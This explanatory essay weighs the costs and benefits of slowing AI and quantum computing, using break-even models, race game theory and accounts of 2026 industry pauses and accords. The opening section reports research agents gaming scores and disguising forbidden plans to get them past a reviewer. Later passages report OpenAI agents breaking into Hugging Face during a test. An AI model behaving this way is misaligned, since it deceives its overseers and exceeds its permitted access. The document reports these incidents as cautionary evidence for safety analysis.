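Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For each fault, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the longer conversations that another AI system conducted to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of safety experience to spend up to eight hours each on a method of their own. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had chosen, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and each person earned $150.

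The comparison favours the agents. They could try something, see the score and try again, while the people had to submit one idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so the company has a stake in the result, but the team has published its code and benchmarks.

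In a more realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. The corrected version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. The early version had already received some safety training, and the audit did not test for other faults.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), usually by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

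The approach depends on someone having already identified the fault and built a good test for it, but many of the most important faults have no such test. It also depends on quick feedback. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that safety will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Both kinds of research could then speed up while safety fell further behind.

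*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes a worse outcome. Much safety research involves judgements that no benchmark can score. Even honest automated researchers doing their best might produce convincing work on those questions with serious errors that neither people nor other agents would notice. A company that trusted this work would release an unsafe model that it could have held back if it had known the work had failed.

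## What would going slower cost?

If a life-saving technology is delayed for a year, the people it would have saved in that year die. For AI, that could mean anything from very few deaths to tens of millions, depending mainly on how much AI can do for medicine. Delaying quantum computers would probably lead to far fewer deaths, but there is also less reason to delay them, because organisations can remove most of the danger by replacing their encryption.

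### The deaths a delay would cause

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people who die shortly before superintelligent AI arrives lose a great deal, because it could cure diseases and perhaps reverse ageing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on building such a system, titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity's position to that of a heart patient choosing between a dangerous operation and a fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

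Deaths from delay are easy to overlook. If an AI system helped design a drug that killed a hundred patients, their families would know whom to blame. But if a good drug arrived a year late because a developer held the system back, the death certificates of people who died waiting would just list cancer or heart failure. Those people matter as much as the patients killed by the drug, but an official can lose their job only over the patients the drug killed. Slower growth also has hidden victims, since it leaves families and governments in poor countries with less to spend on clean water, vaccines and clinics.

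The argument holds only to the extent that the cure depends on the delayed system. During a pause on new frontier models, researchers could still use existing models for drug discovery. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to spread. But a year's delay at the start of that process still delays a cure by a year, unless laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test.

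### A break-even for one year's delay

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows what a delay has to achieve to be worth its cost. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived but might also kill everyone. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives. If developers use the year to cut the chance of human extinction by *p*, the delay saves 8.2 billion × *p* lives on average. The two are equal when

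*p* = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

So the delay saves more living people than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would be enough, but lowering it from 10% to 9.5% would not. Other assumptions move the figure a long way:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death | 0.7 percentage points |
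| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents every death, but each person saved gains only 10 years, while the average living person has 40 left | 0.2 points |
| AI prevents every death, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |

The third row is lower because most people who die in a given year are old or ill. But if AI also stopped people from ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years to gain as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.7. The 100 billion in the last row is roughly the number of people who would be born over the next 750 years at today's rate.

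In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the galaxies around our own, every second of delay would lose about 100 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed. Because the galaxies will last for billions of years, a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while extinction would lose them all. He calculated that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. This follows only if possible people count as much as living ones, and many philosophers deny that anyone has a duty to bring more people into existence.

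Delay can also be dangerous. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) points out that superintelligent AI could reduce other threats, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it prolongs them. If those threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction per year and AI would remove them, the break-even would rise from about 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points. In the version with 100 billion future people, it would nearly triple, from 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points.

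In all these cases, the benefit of waiting a year depends on how much that year's work would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is. If the risk is 50% and nobody knows how to lower it, waiting a year gains nothing, though never building the system might still be wise. If the risk is 2% and a year of testing would halve it, waiting is worth it.

Nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through one scenario using the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the most advanced developer goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes at the original speed,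 the chance falls to 8%. The delay is at most a year, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario's central estimate, seven and a half months would keep the monthly risk under the scenario's limit, and customers would lose about 4%.

Losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction, but a 67-point fall in that risk is nearly a hundred times the break-even of 0.7 points. On these terms, the delay would still be worth it even if Gan's scenario exaggerates the benefit tenfold. But the scenario depends on guesses about the quantities in dispute. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 0.5%, for example, would not accept that any amount of research could reduce it by 0.7 points.

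### Jones on wealth and risk

Growth is a benefit too, and the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk it could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, compared with the usual 2%, but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. He stresses that he made up the 1%. People should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

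growth rate / extinction rate = 10% / 1% = 10

In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for another dollar. How long people should run the AI therefore depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number, γ.

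With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% total risk of extinction. If the AI carried a 2% risk per year instead, the ratio would be 5, already below 6, and they should never switch it on.

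In a second model, people take the whole risk once, on the day they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk because it would add little to a person's welfare. In that case, welfare today is 6 on a scale where death is 0, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. The gain is therefore at most a sixth, and ordinary growth would provide much of it anyway.

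Longer lives change the answer far more, because deaths avoided and deaths risked are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". The last column shows the result if AI cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The economic case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mainly on AI improving medicine, and someone who expects it to bring wealth but few cures should accept very little risk.

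In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, it can push the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" also counts future generations but recommends patience, because it compares getting the benefits now with getting them later, while Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. If people can wait and still get the longer lives at a lower risk, Jones's high figures are no reason to hurry.

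Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to allow a pause. In that version, as corrected in August 2025, pausing is best in some cases. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, so they would accept less risk than his tables suggest.

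### When faster growth is safer

Another argument against delay is that moving slowly through a dangerous period means spending longer in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, assume that each level of technology, *A*, carries some annual risk of catastrophe, δ(*A*). If technology advances at speed *s*(*A*) when it is at that level, the total risk is

∫ δ(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*

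Doubling the speed halves both the time spent at each level and the risk at that level. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, since any fixed annual risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

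Wealth strengthens the effect. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the extra consumption, while rich ones can give some of it up for safety. The annual risk may therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. In a simulation with a current risk of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

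The model fits a speedup of all technology better than a speedup of AI alone. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and survival goes from possible to impossible. People who are alarmed about AI believe something similar is happening now, with AI's capabilities growing faster than our understanding of how to make it safe.

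The result also changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies rather than living with existing ones, as in Bostrom's urn. If each new technology carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last, speed doesn't change the total risk. But going slower is safer if introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing the same ones in sequence. This may well be the case for AI, since developers often replace a model before anyone has finished studying it.

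Finally, the wealth effect depends on governments buying safety when they can afford it. A commenter in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that countries build dangerous weapons out of fear of conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they don't oppose regulating risky technologies. The later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", but this doesn't show that the present pace of AI is below that rate.

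### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations out and asks what would be best for people who are already alive. It starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then raise average life expectancy if

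(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This answer is based on averages, and most people would reject the bet. At a 97% risk, everyone almost certainly dies at once, but a 3% chance of a 1,400-year life is enough to offset that in the average. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and his later models give each extra year less value than the one before. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the calculation in favour of speed while ignoring its simplifying assumptions. Bostrom says in the paper that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

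In the paper's more useful models, the launch can wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is usually under ten years. It is short when research goes very quickly, because the risk soon becomes acceptable, and when research goes very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

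These models probably overstate the cost of a short delay. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before launch. If people have 40 years left on average, that rate is 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.7%, because most people are not yet near the end of their lives. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's rate, but by only about 0.6 points at the actual rate.

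Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly instead of studying weaker predecessors. He therefore recommends developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on how the system performs in tests during that time, with repeated failures extending it.

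A pause at that point is safe only if the finished system can do no harm during the pause. Bostrom's model places most of the danger from AI at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Gan's model accounts for this better because it includes some risk for every month a powerful system is in operation, even when nobody is building a stronger one.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, sick or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, while a healthy child can wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier date. But the people who decide are mostly neither old nor poor. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

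### Would a pause end in a jump?

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still oppose a pause because they expect an overhang, in which chips and ideas accumulate during the pause and developers use them all at once when it ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Progress would be more explosive than if it had never stopped, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, a pause could last until ordinary home computers could run dangerous models, which no government could then control.

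Gan's scenario lets us estimate the size of the jump. A developer's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during a year's pause. If that makes research twice as fast, work that would have taken 18 months without the pause takes about 11 months after it, and the final system arrives only about five months late. After a three-month pause, the developer would have only about 40% more computing power, so the jump would be much smaller.

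This weakens the argument that a pause would delay cures. If progress catches up afterward, cures arrive only a little later than they otherwise would have. In the example, patients lose five months rather than twelve. The larger the dangerous jump that critics predict after a pause, the weaker their case that it would delay medical progress by its full length.

For the jump to happen and be dangerous, several things have to be true:

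- Companies keep buying chips during the pause. They need some to serve customers, but investors may pay for fewer if no new models are coming.
- Ideas keep improving without large experiments on the most capable systems. Researchers can still do theory and small tests, but they can't tell which ideas work at full scale.
- Nothing stops developers from using everything they have saved up on the day the pause ends.
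- The faster progress adds more danger than the safety research done during the pause removes.

Governments could prevent much of the jump by also limiting the supply of chips or by lifting the pause in stages. Gan suggests using the extra chips for safety instead. A developer that normally uses half its computing power to make models more capable would, after a year's wait, need only an eighth of its computing power to make the same progress at the original speed, and the rest could go to safety research. Someone would have to enforce this just when every developer most wants to catch up, and the plan assumes that developers elsewhere, including in China, haven't used the year to get ahead.

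No leading developer has stopped for a year, so nobody has seen how large the jump would be. The overhang is a stronger reason to end a pause gradually than to never pause.

Bostrom's other concerns are more political. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A pause that exempts national security could push the most dangerous work into military programmes, where outsiders can see less of it. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the death toll would then include everyone AI could ever have saved, rather than one year of deaths.

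### Slowing quantum computers

Slowing quantum computing would delay any benefits it brings. The best-founded hope is that quantum computers will simulate molecules and materials that ordinary computers handle poorly, which could help chemists design catalysts, batteries or drugs. No such simulation has yet saved a patient's life, so there is no basis for estimating how many deaths a year's delay would cause. Delay could still harm people who would have benefited from a drug in 2045, and they are as easy to overlook as the victims of any other delay.

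Quantum computing also poses a smaller danger than AI. The choice is between two ways of protecting data, and a code-breaking quantum computer is very unlikely to cause human extinction, so the break-even calculation for extinction doesn't apply.

Mosca's inequality implies that a one-year delay in building a quantum computer that can break current encryption gives new messages the same protection as migrating to quantum-resistant encryption a year sooner. But a bank can change its own encryption without anyone's permission, while a delay requires every country able to build the computer to hold back. The intelligence services that would gain most from cheating would also be the hardest to inspect.

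Migration has smaller drawbacks than a worldwide agreement of that kind. In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the US government's priority systems to new encryption would cost about $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems. That is expensive for a software upgrade, and private companies will have to pay for their own, but afterwards everyone can have both the new encryption and useful quantum computers.

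Slowing the development of quantum computers would keep messages that an adversary has already recorded secret for longer, which new encryption can't do. But the adversary with the most recordings is probably an intelligence service, and a slowdown of public research wouldn't apply to a secret programme. It would also deprive defenders of published research, such as Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA, that helps them judge how much time they have left.

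## Why is it hard for AI developers to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, who still benefit from whatever safety its caution provides. Many people who build AI would like the whole field to slow down, but few companies want to go first. In 2026 the leading American developers stopped some of their work, usually for a few weeks, though outsiders could rarely check what they had stopped.

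### A race between two companies

A hypothetical game illustrates the problem. Two companies are racing to build a very powerful AI system, and each can either take care or hurry. The winner gets 10 points, but if either company causes a disaster, both lose 20 points and neither gets the prize.

- If both take care, each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 2%.
- If only one hurries, it wins 80% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 6%.
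- If both hurry, each wins half the time, and the chance of disaster is 10%.

A company that takes care against a careful rival can expect

0.98 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 4.5

If it hurries instead, it can expect

0.94 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 6.32

The table gives the other results, and repeats the calculation for a disaster that costs each company 100:

| What the company does | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
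|---|---|---|
| Takes care, disaster costs 20 | 4.5 | 0.68 |
| Hurries, disaster costs 20 | 6.32 | 2.5 |
| Takes care, disaster costs 100 | 2.9 | −4.12 |
| Hurries, disaster costs 100 | 1.52 | −5.5 |

When a disaster causes a loss of 20, each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry, even if neither is reckless, and get 2.5 each, although they would have got 4.5 each by taking care. When the loss is 100, each company does better by taking care, whatever its rival does, although the prize and the odds are the same. The better choice changes from hurrying to taking care at a loss of about 65, or six and a half times the prize.

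Nobody knows the real cost of an AI disaster, so companies act on what they believe. An executive who thinks a disaster would mean a lawsuit and a bad quarter will hurry, while one who thinks it would mean human extinction should not. Beliefs about the odds of a disaster matter too. Suppose a company accepts the cost of 100 but thinks that each company that hurries adds only one percentage point of risk, not four. Hurrying is then the better choice again if the rival takes care, because it yields 4.76 and taking care yields 2.9.

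The companies may also disagree about how much a disaster would cost. If one believes the cost is 100 and the other believes it is 20, the more worried company takes care while the other hurries. The careful company wins only one race in five, and the chance of disaster is still 6%. This is why people who fear the technology often doubt that their own caution will achieve much.

In this game, an agreement not to hurry could work even with a mild penalty for breaking it. When a disaster costs 20, a company gains 1.82 by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so a fine of 2 would be enough if inspectors always caught the offender. If they caught it half the time, the fine would have to be about 4. It is harder to find someone who can tell whether a company is hurrying.

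AI companies compete repeatedly, which makes it easier for them to slow down together, because each can retaliate this year if a rival raced ahead last year. But the threat of retaliation works poorly if companies think the next system might decide the race permanently.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-company game, each company knows the odds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) varies how much teams know about each other and finds, surprisingly, that knowing more can increase the risk of an AI disaster.

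Their model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so a team wins mainly by taking fewer precautions than its rivals.

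Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They did this for three levels of knowledge:

- If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose *s* = µ / (*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. Each extra rival and each bit of extra hostility therefore lowers safety.
- If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more precautions than weak ones.
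- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. It can afford complete safety if it is far ahead, but it cuts corners if the runner-up is close.

Putting some numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
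|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first row, two hostile teams take no risks if they know nothing about each other's capability or their own, but the chance of disaster is 42% if they can see both. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains too little from cutting corners to justify the danger, but once it knows its rival is just behind, it can see that the risk is worth taking. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

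AI developers are much closer to knowing everything about one another's capabilities than to knowing nothing. Public leaderboards show them how near their rivals are, sometimes within days of a release, and Anthropic's competitors also learned of METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Openness can still be useful, because an agreement to slow down requires developers to know about one another's precautions. The race model covers only knowledge of capability, since its teams can't make agreements. An inspector could make the race safer by confirming that a rival had paused without revealing how good its AI systems were.

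In the model, a disaster is also never worse than a rival's victory at full enmity. Anyone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone, including the winner, would therefore expect sensible teams to take more care than these figures imply.

### The letter, the pledge and the statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories refused. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

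In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that in September 2026 there were still no standards for what evaluators inside an AI company should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. People could have started working on those questions in 2023 without better models to study.

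A company can also promise to stop on its own, as Anthropic did in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier AI safety framework. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the company promised not to release a model its tests showed was too risky until it had adequate safeguards.

Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained a model that needed the third. It wrote this promise itself and could change it. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published detailed tests for the fourth level. Anthropic told Obsolete that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment and that its current policy contained general thresholds for the fourth level.

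The larger change came in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leading team's rule in the 2013 model, where precautions depend on the lead. A company that keeps an unconditional pledge while its rivals hurry gets 0.68 in the first game, and Anthropic seems to have decided that it was in that position.

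The new policy relies on Anthropic to set its own goals and deadlines and to declare when it has met them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to become better at finding ways around the company's biological safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic declared that goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. This work is useful, and publishing the goals lets people notice if the company misses one, but nobody has to stop anything if it does.

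In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

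John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a good reason for signing the statement, even though asking for tools can look like a way to avoid using them. He said it would help establish common knowledge that the field might need to coordinate. If each company privately wants an agreement but thinks the others would laugh at it, nobody proposes one. After July, none of the companies could easily believe that only its own staff were worried.

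### What actually stopped

The more substantial pauses of 2026 mostly followed accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the August pauses themselves. The Associated Press and other agencies reported OpenAI's September pause, based on a company document. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter, relays Amodei's account of the Claude Mythos delay.

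| When | What stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Wider release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos | About four months | Customers could see that they didn't have it |
| August | Some OpenAI training by trial and reward, for models it meant to deploy | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic's external hacking tests and some of its riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Anthropic |
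| September | Other training, testing and use with tools of OpenAI's most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| September | The October release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Customers could see that they didn't have it |
| November | The main training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators inside the company |

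Outsiders can see whether a product has been released, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The pauses they could check were therefore delayed releases, which do little to prevent accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but it still had the model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised.

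Most of these pauses also happened only because of an accident. In the two-company game, an accident can change an executive's best choice by persuading them that disasters are more likely or more harmful than they seemed. This is encouraging as long as the accidents stay small.

### Evaluators and an accord

Amodei's essay of 12 September gave two reasons for slowing down: recursive self-improvement had sped up AI progress since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a fanatical collective. He feared that a similar swarm with better skills and the same faults might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

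Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to get authoritarian governments to join. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training. His essay didn't stop any training, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

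He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because such agreements usually exist to raise prices. Two companies that signed a contract to slow down could therefore end up in court.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun this work and METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, so Accenture will need to show that it can criticise a business partner.

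The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but thinks it has partly failed in practice. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving evaluators all the access they promised, because even a company with nothing to hide has trade secrets to protect. This secrecy may have a use, since in the 2013 model rivals who learn how far ahead a company is may cut corners to catch up, but it also limits what evaluators can confirm.

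On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

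The accord didn't stop anything, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord doesn't prescribe a testing method. Still, companies that had said little about outside evaluation are now committed to it, and a board committee that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim later that it wasn't told.

### Six weeks in November

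The pause that most visibly set a developer back was Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation and announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, which means getting it to behave as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic may extend the delay.

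According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work during the pause, and was moving over 100 more employees. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report, adds that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems. Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. But UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

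Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is much shorter than the seven and a half months that keep the risk within bounds in Gan's scenario. But the delay shows that a company can postpone its most important training run without an accident forcing it to, which sceptics of any slowdown might have doubted.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay shows much, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training start, and Anthropic decides when its own safety work is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause.

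Tech Trenches itself supplies one piece of better evidence. In October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month. Lying in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the delay was probably real. The essay presented the delay as responsible leadership, although the prospectus described it as a risk to the business.

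WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day. Investors already knew about the delay, and Tech Trenches explains that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. The rise therefore does not show that investors reward caution.

### Do the leaders want to lock in their position?

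Many people suspect that leading AI companies call for a slowdown because they want the race to end while they are ahead. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* asked for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Tech Trenches lists more such coincidences, including the November essay, which Amodei published 11 days after the shares began trading.

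The dates are weaker evidence of deliberate timing than they look. Anthropic launched so many models and raised so much money in 2026 that almost any essay would have appeared close to a launch or a financing event. Tech Trenches admits it can't prove that anyone planned the timing.

The argument about cost is stronger. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government tests, resident evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, but these could ruin a small company that is trying to catch up. Rules that apply only to the most capable models spare small companies until they have nearly caught up, which is when they would start to threaten the leaders.

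Anthropic's own lobbying gave the critics more to criticize. In October, a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the part about state law, and by November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed.

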